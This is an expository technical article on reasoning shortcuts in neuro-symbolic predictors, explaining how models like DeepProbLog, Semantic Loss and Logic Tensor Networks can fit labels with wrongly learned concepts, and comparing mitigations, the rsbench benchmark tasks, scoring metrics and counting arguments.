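# How well mitigations against reasoning shortcuts work: comparisons on benchmark tasks

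## Reasoning shortcuts and the mitigations proposed against them

Neuro-symbolic artificial intelligence combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules. One common design is the neuro-symbolic predictor. Its neural network, the concept extractor, turns a raw input such as an image into a small set of concepts, which are variables that each have an intended meaning, such as "there is a red light". A reasoning step then derives the final output, the label, from those concepts using rules written in advance.

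The usual small example is adding two handwritten digits. The input is a pair of images from MNIST, a widely used collection of such digits. The concepts are the two digits, and the rule is that the label equals their sum. Given images of a 4 and a 5, the extractor should output 4 and 5, which the rule adds to get 9. Training normally supplies only the images and the sum, because annotating every concept is expensive. The hope is that the rule makes up for the missing annotation, so that a model that gets the sums right also gets the digits right.

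A model can fit its training labels while misreading the digits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the problem by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), gives a training set of two examples, each labelled with the sum of its digits: a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. An extractor that reads all four digits correctly fits both examples, but so does one that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. The training labels cannot distinguish the two extractors, although a new pair of digits can. For a 2 and a 5, the second extractor leads to 10 instead of 7 (author's calculation).

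### What counts as a reasoning shortcut

The formal definition comes from Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. Write $X$ for the input, $Y$ for the label, $K$ for the rules, $G$ for the true concepts and $C$ for the predicted ones. The extractor, with parameters $\theta$, outputs a probability distribution $p_\theta(C \mid X)$. The training objective $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-likelihood, that is, the average log-probability of the correct label over the training set $\mathcal{D}$. A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution for which

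$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, \mathcal{D}, K) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}, \mathcal{D}, K) \quad \text{and} \quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \not\equiv p^*(G \mid X),$$

where $p^*(G \mid X)$ is the true distribution of the concepts given the input. In words, the model fits the training labels as well as any model of its kind could, and its concepts still do not match the true ones.

The condition on the likelihood distinguishes shortcuts from ordinary bad training. A model with wrong concepts and a mediocre likelihood may improve with better optimisation or more examples, but a model at the maximum cannot improve on the objective any further. Real networks only come close to the maximum, so in practice the definition applies approximately. The simplest shortcuts are fixed mappings like the one above, which send each true combination of concepts to one predicted combination. A fixed mapping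 that gives every training label correctly is a deterministic optimum, and every deterministic optimum except the intended mapping is a shortcut. Their number depends on the task and can be counted for small tasks.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the danger with a self-driving car. The extractor reports three concepts from a camera image: red light, green light and pedestrian. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the extractor reports "red light" whenever the image contains a pedestrian or a red light, and never reports "pedestrian". Every decision is still correct, even if the training set covers every possible combination of lights and pedestrians. Now suppose the same extractor is reused in an ambulance, with an added rule that the vehicle may ignore red lights in an emergency. The table shows what happens (author's calculation, for an ambulance in an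 emergency that must still stop for pedestrians).

| True scene | Concepts under the shortcut | Car: correct action | Car: action under the shortcut | Ambulance: correct action | Ambulance: action under the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | go | go | go | go |
| Red light only | Red light | stop | stop | go | go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | stop | stop | stop | **go** |
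| Both | Red light | stop | stop | stop | **go** |

The columns for the car agree in every row, so testing on the original task with labels alone cannot expose the fault. The fault also corrupts explanations. When the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system's explanation would cite a red light that is not there. Formal verification is also affected, since a proof that the car "always stops for pedestrians" is worth little if the variable named "pedestrian" tracks something else.

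In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts do no harm when the only aim is to predict accurate labels that respect the rules, on data like the training data. Shortcuts become a problem when someone interprets the model's concepts or reuses them under different rules.

### How DPL, SL and LTN use the rules

Most comparisons of mitigations use three frameworks, which differ in where the rules enter.

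DeepProbLog (DPL) is a programming language based on probabilistic logic, and it builds the rules into the model itself. It computes the probability of a label as

$$p_\theta(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} u_K(y \mid c)\, p_\theta(c \mid x).$$

The sum runs over every assignment $c$ of values to the concepts. The factor $u_K(y \mid c)$ is zero if $c$ and $y$ together break the rules, and otherwise it is one divided by the number of labels that $c$ permits. When the task is to add two digits, each pair has exactly one sum, so the factor is either one or zero, as Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) write it in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*. The probability of a label is then the total probability of the assignments that entail it.

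In an invented example (author's calculation), the extractor gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 3 and 0.1 of being an 8, and the second image 0.8 of being a 2 and 0.2 of being a 7. The sum 5 arises only from 3 + 2 and has probability 0.72. The sum 10 arises from 3 + 7 and from 8 + 2, so its probability is 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. The remaining 0.02 goes to 15. If the true label is 10, training raises the 0.26, regardless of how the total divides between the two pairs. Shortcuts arise in DPL because an extractor that is certain of 3 and 7 and one that is certain of 8 and 2 both reach the maximum probability.

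DPL gives zero probability to any label that its concepts cannot produce under the rules, which makes it attractive for safety-critical uses. However, the number of terms in its sum can grow exponentially with the number of concepts. DPL keeps the sum manageable with knowledge compilation, which rewrites it as a compact circuit.

The Semantic Loss (SL) takes the rules out of the model and puts them into the training objective, as a penalty:

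$$\mathrm{SL} = -\log \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\, p_\theta(c \mid x).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when $c$ and $y$ satisfy the rules and zero otherwise, so the penalty is zero when the extractor places all its probability on assignments compatible with the correct label. Where each assignment has a single label, the penalty equals the negative logarithm of DPL's label probability. SL differs from DPL in how it predicts the label. In the implementation by Marconato and colleagues, a small extra neural network, with 50 hidden units for the digit tasks, predicts the label from the extractor's raw concept scores. Training minimises an ordinary classification loss on that prediction plus the weighted penalty. SL does not use the rules at test time. The extra network can therefore turn wrong concepts into right labels, even when the concepts do not add up to the label,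 so a good label score is weaker evidence about the concepts of an SL model than about those of DPL.

Logic Tensor Networks (LTN) translate the rules into fuzzy logic, where statements have degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and "and", "or" and "not" are arithmetic operations. In the usual version, "A or B" has the degree $a + b - ab$, so an image with 0.5 for red light and 0.5 for pedestrian satisfies "red light or pedestrian" to the degree 0.75. The training loss is one minus the average degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy the rules. To predict, LTN picks the most probable concepts and then the label that best satisfies the rules given those concepts. LTN avoids DPL's sum over all assignments, but according to the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, it tends to get stuck in local minima more easily, and two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule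 can produce different losses.

Switching between these frameworks does not remove the problem. If a fixed mapping yields the correct label for every training example, then the correct label has probability one under DPL, the penalty is zero under SL, and the rules hold to degree one under LTN. Marconato and colleagues use this argument to show that all three frameworks have the same deterministic optima whenever the true concepts determine the label. The frameworks can still reach different optima, because they treat uncertain concepts differently during training.

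### Four causes, and the mitigations that address them

Marconato and colleagues trace shortcuts to four features of the learning problem: the rules, the training data, the loss and the architecture of the extractor. A wrong mapping remains possible if the network can represent it, if it produces the right label under the rules for every combination of concepts in the training data, and if no other term of the loss penalizes it. Each of the five mitigations that researchers compare most often makes one of these conditions harder to meet.

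**The rules and multi-task learning.** Suppose the label is $2C_1 + C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are binary concepts. Each of the four combinations has its own label, so a model that predicts every label correctly must also predict every concept correctly. If the rule is instead "$C_1$ or $C_2$", three of the four combinations share a label, and a model can confuse them while still predicting the label correctly. The direct remedy is to add constraints. In the driving example, a rule that red and green lights exclude each other would expose an extractor that reports a pedestrian as a red light, provided that some training images show a pedestrian together with a green light. For addition, no constraint can be added without changing what addition means.

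Multi-task learning trains one extractor on several tasks that share the same concepts but have different rules, and it minimizes the average of the task losses. The added tasks constrain the extractor because an optimal mapping has to satisfy all the sets of rules at once. The method needs no concept annotations, but each additional task needs its own labels, and practitioners have to find tasks that resolve the right ambiguities.

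That last requirement is easy to underestimate, as the two-example training set from the overview shows. If the model must also predict whether the first digit is greater than the second, the shortcut described earlier is excluded, but Marconato and colleagues note that another survives, which reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. They recommend pairing the sum with the product instead, and state that only the intended mapping then fits both examples. This seems to be a mistake, because neither sums nor products depend on order, so an extractor that swaps 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, still gets every label right. Training on the sum, the product and the comparison together would leave only the intended mapping (author's calculation).

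**The training data and concept supervision (C).** Adding examples can help against a shortcut only if they contain new combinations. If the two-example set also contains 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, an extractor that processes each image separately must read 5 as 5, and the other sums then determine how it reads 4, 3 and 2. But wider coverage can't rule out every shortcut, because some, like the one in the car example, fit even an exhaustive training set.

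Concept supervision adds the missing information directly. Some training examples carry the true values $g_i$ of a chosen set $I$ of concepts, and the objective gains the term

$$\sum_{i \in I} \log p_\theta(C_i = g_i \mid x),$$

which rewards the extractor for giving those values a high probability. (The short paper of March 2023 by Marconato and colleagues used a squared distance between predicted and true concepts instead.) A few annotations can reach further than themselves, because the rules pass them on: once the extractor reads 4 correctly, the example with the label 9 forces it to read 5 correctly as well.

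This mitigation can require a lot of annotation. A sufficiently flexible extractor may fit the annotated combinations and remain wrong on all the others, so in the worst case, excluding every shortcut requires annotating every possible combination. Large pretrained models could supply the annotations more cheaply, but they make mistakes even on basic concepts, which would add noise to training. The 2023 analysis classifies this mitigation under the data and the 2026 overview classifies it under the loss. Both are reasonable, since it needs new data and a new loss term.

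**The loss, reconstruction (R) and entropy regularisation (H).** The label likelihood rewards nothing except correct labels. Reconstruction adds the demand that the concepts retain enough information to rebuild the input. The extractor outputs, besides the concepts $c$, a style code $z$ for features such as handwriting that do not affect the label. A second network, the decoder, tries to recover the image from both, and training minimises

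$$\mathcal{R}(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(c, z) \sim p_\theta(c, z \mid x)}\left[\log p_\psi(x \mid c, z)\right],$$

where $p_\psi$ is the decoder's distribution over images. If the extractor reads both 2 and 5 as 4, the decoder receives the same concept for two different shapes and must often draw the wrong one. Reconstruction thus works against shortcuts that merge concepts.

Reconstruction does not prevent shortcuts that rename the digits. The mapping of 2 to 4, 3 to 1, 4 to 3 and 5 to 6 keeps all four digits distinct, and a decoder can learn to draw a 2 whenever it receives the concept 4. The argument for reconstruction also depends on the style code $z$ staying separate from the concepts. If information about the digit leaked into $z$, the decoder could draw the digit without using the concept. Reconstruction requires no annotation, but it requires a decoder and more computation. It suits clean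 images of single digits far better than street scenes, where rebuilding a pedestrian would first require isolating the person from the background.

Entropy regularisation is the cheapest of the five. It adds the loss

$$1 - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} H_{m_i}\left[p_\theta(C_i)\right],$$

where $k$ is the number of concepts, $p_\theta(C_i)$ is the distribution of the $i$-th predicted concept averaged over the data (in practice, over a batch of examples), and $H_{m_i}$ is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly that distribution spreads over its $m_i$ possible values, scaled so that 1 means perfectly even. The loss reaches zero when the model uses all values of every concept equally often. A model that gets by with three of the ten digits pays a penalty.

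The regulariser adds one line to the loss and needs no annotation or decoder. However, an even spread over the wrong values satisfies it just as well as an even spread over the right ones. Marconato and colleagues treat it as a heuristic and give no theorem on how many shortcuts it removes. It can also favour incorrect predictions. If pedestrians appear in one image out of fifty, the regulariser still favours an extractor that reports them in half the images.

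**The architecture and disentanglement.** An extractor that processes both digit images together can represent mappings that depend on the whole pair. It can read a 3 next to a 2 as 4 and 1, and a 3 next to a 5 as 3 and 5. It can also report the digits in the wrong order throughout, since the sum stays the same. Disentanglement removes these possibilities by design. Each predicted concept may depend only on its own true concept, so that the distribution factorises:

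$$p_\theta(C \mid G) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} p_\theta(C_j \mid G_j).$$

For digits, this requires one network that processes each image separately, using the same parameters. The network then has to read a 3 the same way in every pair, so each training sum that contains a 3 constrains that reading. Concept supervision also becomes more effective, because annotating a digit in one pair helps the network read that digit in all the others.

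Disentanglement requires no concept annotations, but the input must fall into separate parts, each with its own concepts. Two MNIST images are already separate. For a street scene, the designer needs either bounding boxes around the objects, which data sets rarely provide, or an object detector, whose errors then affect training. Even when the input is easy to split, disentanglement leaves in place every shortcut that misreads a digit consistently, such as the mapping in the two-example training set.

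Since the mitigations exclude different wrong mappings, it makes sense to combine them. Disentanglement can be combined freely with the others because it changes the network and adds nothing to the loss. C, R and H each add a loss term whose weight has to be tuned, and Marconato and colleagues warn in their 2026 overview that a loss with many such terms can become hard to optimise.

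## The benchmark tasks and how results are scored

Label scores cannot reveal a shortcut, so testing a mitigation requires a task where shortcuts are possible and data that include the true concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight such tasks. It also provides code for scoring concepts and a solver that counts a task's shortcuts before anyone trains a model.

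### The eight tasks in rsbench

Three of the tasks are arithmetic, three are logical and two concern driving. Some are new and others come from earlier papers. MNAdd-Half and MNAdd-EvenOdd are the suite's names for the tasks known in other papers as MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd.

| Task | Input | Label | Data generator | Out-of-distribution split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNMath | Several digits | Results of a system of equations | Yes | Set by the user |
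| MNIST-Half | Two digits from 0 to 4 | Their sum | No | 1,080 examples |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Two digits | Their sum | No | 5,040 examples |
| MNLogic | Several images of a 0 or a 1 | Whether a logical formula holds | Yes | Set by the user |
| Kand-Logic | Coloured shapes in several images | Whether the images share a pattern | Yes | Set by the user |
| CLE4EVR | A rendered 3D scene | Whether two objects match in shape and colour | Yes | Set by the user |
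| BDD-OIA | A dashcam image | Which of four driving actions are safe | No | None |
| SDD-OIA | A rendered traffic scene | Which of four driving actions are safe | Yes | 1,000 examples |

In MNMath, the rules might be $y_1 = 2c_1 + c_2$ and $y_2 = c_3 + c_4$. The label for the digits 2, 2, 3 and 4 is (6, 7), and a model that reads 3 as 4 and 4 as 3 still predicts it correctly. In MNLogic, the digits 0 and 1 stand for false and true, and the default formula is the exclusive or (XOR), which is true when an odd number of inputs are 1. CLE4EVR shows objects that vary in shape, colour, size and material, and an image is positive if at least two objects share both shape and colour. If the training images omit some combinations, a model can learn to mistake blue cones for red pyramids and vice versa without losing label accuracy.

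The generators let researchers control how much room a task leaves for shortcuts. A short configuration file sets the rule, the number of examples and the combinations of concept values that may appear in training. The generator can put the remaining combinations into an out-of-distribution split, a test set that differs from the training data in a known way. SDD-OIA's split instead keeps the concepts and changes the rule, as in the ambulance example.

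An earlier experiment shows why these splits matter. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained DPL, SL and LTN on MNIST-Half, where the training sums determine the meaning of only the digit 0. On the kinds of sums seen in training, all three frameworks predicted at least 90% of the labels correctly but only about 43% of the concepts. On other sums, label accuracy was barely above zero, while concept accuracy stayed at about 40%. Label accuracy therefore revealed the poorly learned concepts only on the kinds of sums not seen in training.

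### MNIST-EvenOdd

MNIST-EvenOdd is ordinary digit addition with most of the digit pairs removed from training. Marconato and colleagues, who used it for their 2023 comparison of mitigations, kept these sums:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

Counting both orders, this makes 16 of the 100 possible pairs, 8 with only even digits and 8 with only odd digits. The training set has 6,720 examples, the validation set 1,920 and the test set 960. The out-of-distribution split in rsbench has 5,040 examples, which is consistent with 60 for each of the 84 missing pairs (author's calculation).

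The choice of sums allows shortcuts in two ways. First, the even and odd digits produce the same three sums, 6, 10 and 12, and no training pair mixes the two groups, so an extractor can read the even digits independently of the odd ones. Second, every pair contains one digit below 5 and one digit from 5 to 9. An extractor can therefore add a constant to every low digit and subtract the same constant from every high digit, and all the sums remain correct. It can also use different constants for the even and odd digits, as long as every result stays between 0 and 9. The table gives two shortcuts of this kind (author's calculation).

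| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of 2 for even digits, 3 for odd digits | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Shift of 5 for all digits | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both mappings give the correct total for every training sum while misidentifying every digit. The first maps 4 + 8 to 6 + 6, and the second maps it to 9 + 3. Each mapping assigns a given digit the same value in every pair, so disentanglement does not rule out either.

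The first mapping uses only the digits 2, 4 and 6. An extractor that reads each image separately needs at least three digits to get all the training sums right (author's calculation). Marconato and colleagues inspected the runs with the best label scores and found that DPL and LTN without further mitigation used only the minimum of three digits.

The second mapping is harder to detect. Its shifts cancel whenever a low digit is paired with a high one, so it also gives the right sum for 34 of the 84 pairs missing from training (author's calculation). A model could therefore get about 40% of the labels right on the out-of-distribution split without reading any digit correctly.

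### Kand-Logic

Kand-Logic, named after the painter Wassily Kandinsky, uses inputs made of several small images, each containing three objects. Each object is a square, triangle or circle and is red, blue or yellow. The ready-made data has three images per input, so a model has to recover the shape and colour of nine objects, or 18 concepts in total. The label is a single yes or no. There are 4,000 examples for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing.

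Under the default pattern, each image falls into one of three cases for colour: all the objects share a colour, exactly two do, or none do. The same three cases apply to shape. The label is "yes" if all the images fall into the same case for colour, or if they all fall into the same case for shape. For example, if the first image has two red objects and a blue one, the second has two yellow objects and a red one, and the third has two blue objects and a yellow one, then exactly two objects share a colour in each image, so the label is "yes" whatever the shapes are.

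This rule depends only on which objects share a colour or shape. An extractor that reads red as blue, blue as yellow and yellow as red still identifies those matches correctly. Colour and shape each have three values and play the same part in the rule, so the extractor can also report every colour as a shape and every shape as a colour. With six ways to name the colours, six ways to name the shapes and the choice of whether to exchange the two, there are 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 mappings that produce the correct label for every possible input, only one of which is intended (author's calculation).

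Shortcuts on MNIST-EvenOdd come from missing data, and training on all 100 pairs would remove them if the extractor reads each image separately. A larger training set would not remove the shortcuts on Kand-Logic, because the ambiguity comes from the rule itself. A mitigation that works on one of these tasks may therefore fail on the other.

### How the scores work

The F1 score combines two rates. For the digit 4, precision is the share of images read as 4 that really show a 4, and recall is the share of images showing a 4 that the model reads as 4. The score is

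$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Macro-averaging computes this score for each value separately and then takes the plain mean, so rare values count as much as common ones. Concept F1 is this average for the predicted concepts, and label F1 is the same average for the predicted labels. For the driving tasks, Bortolotti and colleagues compute an F1 score for each of the 21 yes-or-no concepts and each of the four actions, then average within each group. Some papers report scores as fractions and others as percentages; all scores below are on a scale from 0 to 100.

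A concept confusion matrix shows which errors cause a low concept F1. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is how often the model predicts $j$ when the true value is $i$. If all concepts are correct, only diagonal entries are nonzero. The three-digit shortcut on MNIST-EvenOdd has nonzero entries in only three of the ten columns. The shift of 5 has one nonzero entry in each row and column, all off the diagonal.

Concept collapse condenses one feature of this matrix into a number:

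$$\mathrm{Cls}(C) = 1 - \frac{p}{m}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of concept values in the matrix, and $p$ is the number of values that the model predicts at least once (the number of non-empty columns). For a model that uses three of ten digits, the collapse is $1 - 3/10 = 0.7$, or 70 on the scale from 0 to 100. The seven digits it never predicts each have an F1 of zero, so its macro-averaged concept F1 can't exceed 30 (author's calculation).

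Low collapse shows that a model has not merged many values, but not that the values have their intended meaning. The shift of 5 uses all ten digits, so its collapse is 0, but its concept F1 is also 0. Bortolotti and colleagues found the same effect in trained models with MNLogic. They trained DPL to compute the XOR of four digits, with a separate network for each digit. Swapping 0 and 1 in two of the four positions, or in all four, leaves the result unchanged. Over five random seeds, DPL reached a label F1 of 99 and a collapse of 1, with only 51% of the concepts correct.

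The collapse score also has two technical weaknesses. First, a value counts as used even if the model predicts it only once. The same team trained DPL on a version of MNMath with two equations and measured a collapse of 1, a concept accuracy of 11 and a concept F1 of 3. If all digits are equally common, a model that always predicts the same digit has an accuracy of 10 and an F1 of about 2 (author's calculation). DPL may therefore have classified nearly every image as one or two digits and predicted the others just often enough for them to count as used.

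Second, when the test set does not contain every possible value, $m$ counts only the values that occur among the true or predicted concepts. Suppose the test images show only the values 1 and 2, and a model reads them as 3 and 4. Then $m$ is 4, $p$ is 2 and the collapse is 50, even though the model distinguishes the two values (author's calculation). This matters most for the driving tasks, where rsbench treats each combination of 21 concepts as one value and the test set contains only a fraction of the combinations.

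### Baseline results on the two tasks

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on both tasks, with ten random seeds each. DPL and LTN use the rules. The other three do not:

- A concept bottleneck model (CBM) predicts concepts first, but it learns the step from concepts to label as a single linear layer.
- A plain neural network (NN) maps the images directly to the label.
- CLIP is a large model pretrained to match images with captions. A small network, trained on CLIP's description of each image, predicts the label.

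The table gives means and standard deviations over the ten seeds, converted from fractions. The test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

| Model | EvenOdd: label F1 | EvenOdd: concept F1 | EvenOdd: collapse | Kand-Logic: label F1 | Kand-Logic: concept F1 | Kand-Logic: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 94 ± 4 | 6 ± 8 | 61 ± 8 | 87 ± 15 | 25 ± 9 | 69 ± 4 |
| LTN | 66 ± 10 | 5 ± 6 | 70 ± 1 | 77 ± 9 | 35 ± 4 | 0 ± 1 |
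| CBM (some concept labels) | 89 ± 13 | 44 ± 7 | 9 ± 9 | 36 ± 4 | 59 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |
| NN (concepts extracted afterwards) | 57 ± 38 | 7 ± 3 | 29 ± 34 | 72 ± 8 | 33 ± 1 | 17 ± 1 |
| CLIP (concepts extracted afterwards) | 62 ± 14 | 4 ± 1 | 48 ± 17 | 99 ± 1 | 32 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |

DPL on MNIST-EvenOdd is a clear example of a reasoning shortcut. It predicts almost all the sums correctly but almost none of the digits, and its collapse of 61 corresponds to predicting about four distinct digits. LTN's collapse of 70 hardly varies between seeds and corresponds to predicting exactly three distinct digits. But LTN's label F1 is only 66, so poor optimisation, rather than a shortcut, may explain some of its wrong digits.

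On Kand-Logic, LTN has a collapse of 0, which means it uses the whole vocabulary. But its concept F1 is 35, hardly better than the roughly 33 expected from guessing at random among three colours or three shapes (author's calculation). DPL has a collapse of 69, which means it merges values. If the score treats each pairing of a shape with a colour as one value, DPL uses about three of the nine values (author's calculation).

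By contrast, CBM scores best on concepts and worst on labels in this task. Its label F1 is 36, close to the 33 a model would get by always giving the same answer on a balanced test set (author's calculation). Bortolotti and colleagues suspect that a linear layer is too simple to express the pattern.

CBM's concept scores also depend partly on annotation. Without concept labels, a CBM would be a plain network, so the team supplied 100 annotated examples for MNIST-EvenOdd and 20 for Kand-Logic. The MNIST-EvenOdd annotations covered only the digits 3, 4, 8 and 9. Perfect scores on those four digits and zero on the other six would give a concept F1 of 40 (author's calculation), and CBM reached 44. Its lead over DPL may therefore come almost entirely from the annotated digits.

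The concept scores of NN and CLIP are even less reliable, because these models have no concept outputs and the team had to estimate their concepts after training, using TCAV. For each concept, TCAV trains a linear classifier on the network's internal activations to separate examples that contain the concept from those that do not. The classifier defines a direction in activation space, and the concept counts as present if moving in that direction raises the model's output. TCAV can miss a concept that the network represents in a form no linear classifier can separate.

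The choice of layer also affects the result. For NN on MNIST-EvenOdd, collapse rises from 0 in the first layer to 29 in the last layer examined, while concept F1 stays between 7 and 10. On Kand-Logic, NN has a collapse of 17 in the main results but 0 for every layer in the appendix. The direction of the error is also uncertain. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the low collapse of NN and CLIP partly to noise from TCAV, but they warn in the appendix that TCAV can make collapse look too high.

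On Kand-Logic, DPL, LTN and CBM received different inputs from NN and CLIP. The team cut out the nine objects in advance for the first three, whose networks processed one object at a time, while NN and CLIP received the complete images.

None of these runs compares a model with and without a mitigation. The suite is meant to make such comparisons possible, and the baselines serve to show how widespread poor concepts are. Some baselines already include a mitigation, an entropy term in the loss. According to the appendix, DPL and LTN had this term on MNIST-EvenOdd, with weights of 1 and 10 respectively. On Kand-Logic, LTN had it with a weight of 0.8 and DPL did not have it. This could explain why LTN used every value on Kand-Logic while DPL used few, but the two frameworks also differ in other ways, so the runs can't show whether the entropy term was the cause.

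Bortolotti and colleagues write that the entropy term encourages diverse concepts, but the formula they print equals the entropy, so adding it to a loss that training minimises would push the model towards fewer values. The sign is probably a misprint, but if the code for MNIST-EvenOdd contained the same error, it would help explain how LTN ended up with three digits despite a weight of 10.

It is also unclear whether the baselines on MNIST-EvenOdd used disentanglement. According to the appendix, every architecture except NN and CLIP processes each digit individually, but the network listed there for DPL and LTN takes an image of both digits and outputs both readings at once. That network would not be disentangled, so many more shortcuts would be possible. Until someone checks the code, the 94 and 6 for DPL should not serve as the "before" figures for a mitigation tested on a disentangled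 model.

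## What counting arguments predict for each mitigation

Researchers know the rules and training combinations of a benchmark task, so they can count how many concept mappings fit the labels before training any model. Repeating the count with a mitigation in place shows how many of those mappings the mitigation removes. If only the intended mapping remains, the mitigation should work on that task, as long as training reaches an optimum.

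### The counting theorem and its assumptions

Marconato and colleagues describe a fixed mapping by a function $\alpha$, which sends each combination of true concepts $g$ to a combination of predicted concepts $\alpha(g)$. The function $\beta_K$ gives the label that the rules $K$ assign to a combination. The number of deterministic optima is

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\left\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta_K(\alpha(g)) = \beta_K(g) \right\}.$$

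Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of mappings that the extractor can represent, and $\mathrm{supp}(G)$ is the set of combinations that occur in the training data. The formula counts the mappings in $\mathcal{A}$ that yield the correct label for every training combination. The intended mapping is always one of them, so a count of 1 means there are no deterministic shortcuts.

The theorem assumes invertibility and determinism. Invertibility means that each input comes from exactly one combination of concepts, so an image that could equally be a 1 or a 7 violates it. Determinism means that the rules give each combination exactly one label. The theorem also applies to the whole data distribution, so it does not cover errors caused by having few examples.

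An extractor can also spread its probability over several readings. Under DPL and SL, every weighted mixture of optimal mappings also has maximum likelihood, so two deterministic optima imply infinitely many others. If both assumptions hold, these mixtures are the only other optima, so a mitigation that leaves the intended mapping as the only deterministic optimum also removes the mixed shortcuts. Without determinism, there can be optima that are not mixtures of deterministic ones, and a low count does not rule them out.

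In practice, DPL and SL cannot represent many mixtures because their extractors predict each concept independently. Take the label 10 and an even mixture of the readings 3 + 7 and 8 + 2. Independent predictions would also put probability on 3 + 2 and 8 + 7, so the label 10 would receive a probability of only 0.5 (author's calculation). Under LTN, a mixture of optima need not be an optimum. In the earlier example, red light and pedestrian at 0.5 each satisfied the "or" rule only to degree 0.75, while setting either one to 1 would satisfy it fully.

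The table lists what each mitigation adds to the condition in the formula.

| Mitigation | What a mapping must also satisfy | Assumptions behind the added condition |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-task learning | $\alpha(g)$ gives the correct label under the rules of every task | Invertibility, determinism |
| Concept supervision (C) | $\alpha_i(g) = g_i$ for each annotated concept $i$ in each annotated combination $g$ | Invertibility |
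| Reconstruction (R) | $\alpha(g) \neq \alpha(g')$ for any two different training combinations | Invertibility, style code separate from the concepts |
| Disentanglement | $\alpha_j(g)$ depends only on $g_j$ | None; it shrinks the set $\mathcal{A}$ |
| Entropy regularisation (H) | No proven condition | None stated |

The intended mapping meets every condition in the table, so in theory it achieves both correct labels and a low mitigation loss under C, R and extra tasks. This isn't guaranteed under H, which favours a uniform spread even when the data are uneven. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues also notes that entropy-based methods come without guarantees.

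### Three-bit XOR with an unrestricted extractor

For the XOR of three bits, the combinations 000, 011, 101 and 110 have the label 0, and the other four have the label 1. Suppose all eight occur in training and the extractor processes the three bits together, so it can map each combination to any of the eight. This allows $8^8$ = 16,777,216 mappings.

A mapping fits the labels if it sends each combination to one with the same label. Each of the four combinations labelled 0 therefore has four possible targets, which gives $4^4 = 256$ choices for that group. The four combinations labelled 1 also have 256 choices. R requires different combinations to have different targets, which reduces the choices for each group to $4! = 24$. C fixes the target of every annotated combination.

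| Mitigation | Calculation | Deterministic optima |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4^4 \cdot 4^4$ | 65,536 |
| C, one annotated combination per label | $4^3 \cdot 4^3$ | 4,096 |
| R | $4! \cdot 4!$ | 576 |
| R and C | $3! \cdot 3!$ | 36 |

R removes more than 99% of the optima but leaves 575 shortcuts. C alone requires annotations for all eight combinations to make the intended mapping the only optimum, because any combination without an annotation has four possible targets. Adding R lowers that requirement to six, three for each label, because the last combination for each label then has only one target left (author's calculation).

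The same method gives a general formula for the number of optima when the training set contains every combination and the extractor is unrestricted. The number is the product of $n_y^{n_y}$ over all labels $y$, where $n_y$ is the number of combinations with that label. For adding two digits, the product is about $5 \times 10^{78}$. For the driving data set BDD-OIA, the factors that Marconato and colleagues list multiply to about $10^{903}$ (author's calculations).

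Disentanglement has a far larger effect here. If one shared network processes each bit separately, only its outputs $\alpha(0)$ and $\alpha(1)$ are undetermined. The combination 000 requires $\alpha(0) \oplus \alpha(0) \oplus \alpha(0) = 0$, where $\oplus$ is XOR, so $\alpha(0) = 0$. The combination 001 then requires $\alpha(1) = 1$. The count falls from 65,536 to 1. Shared disentanglement also solves full digit addition, because the sum of two equal digits, such as 4 + 4 = 8, determines that digit.

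Sharing one network across positions matters as much as processing each position separately. The formal definition of disentanglement allows a different network for each position. With three separate networks, flipping the bits in any two positions leaves the XOR unchanged, so four optima remain, three of which are shortcuts (author's calculation).

### The countrss solver and its count of 24

The product formula does not cover disentangled extractors, and listing all mappings quickly becomes infeasible, so Bortolotti and colleagues include a solver, countrss, in rsbench. It represents a mapping as a matrix $A$ of zeros and ones with $c = A g$, where the binary vectors $g$ and $c$ encode the true and predicted concepts. It then builds a logical formula over the entries of $A$ that holds exactly when the mapping gives the correct label for every training example. Each solution of the formula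 is one optimal mapping. A program called a model counter counts these solutions exactly or, for larger tasks, approximately. The solver works for every task in the suite except BDD-OIA, which does not satisfy the assumptions.

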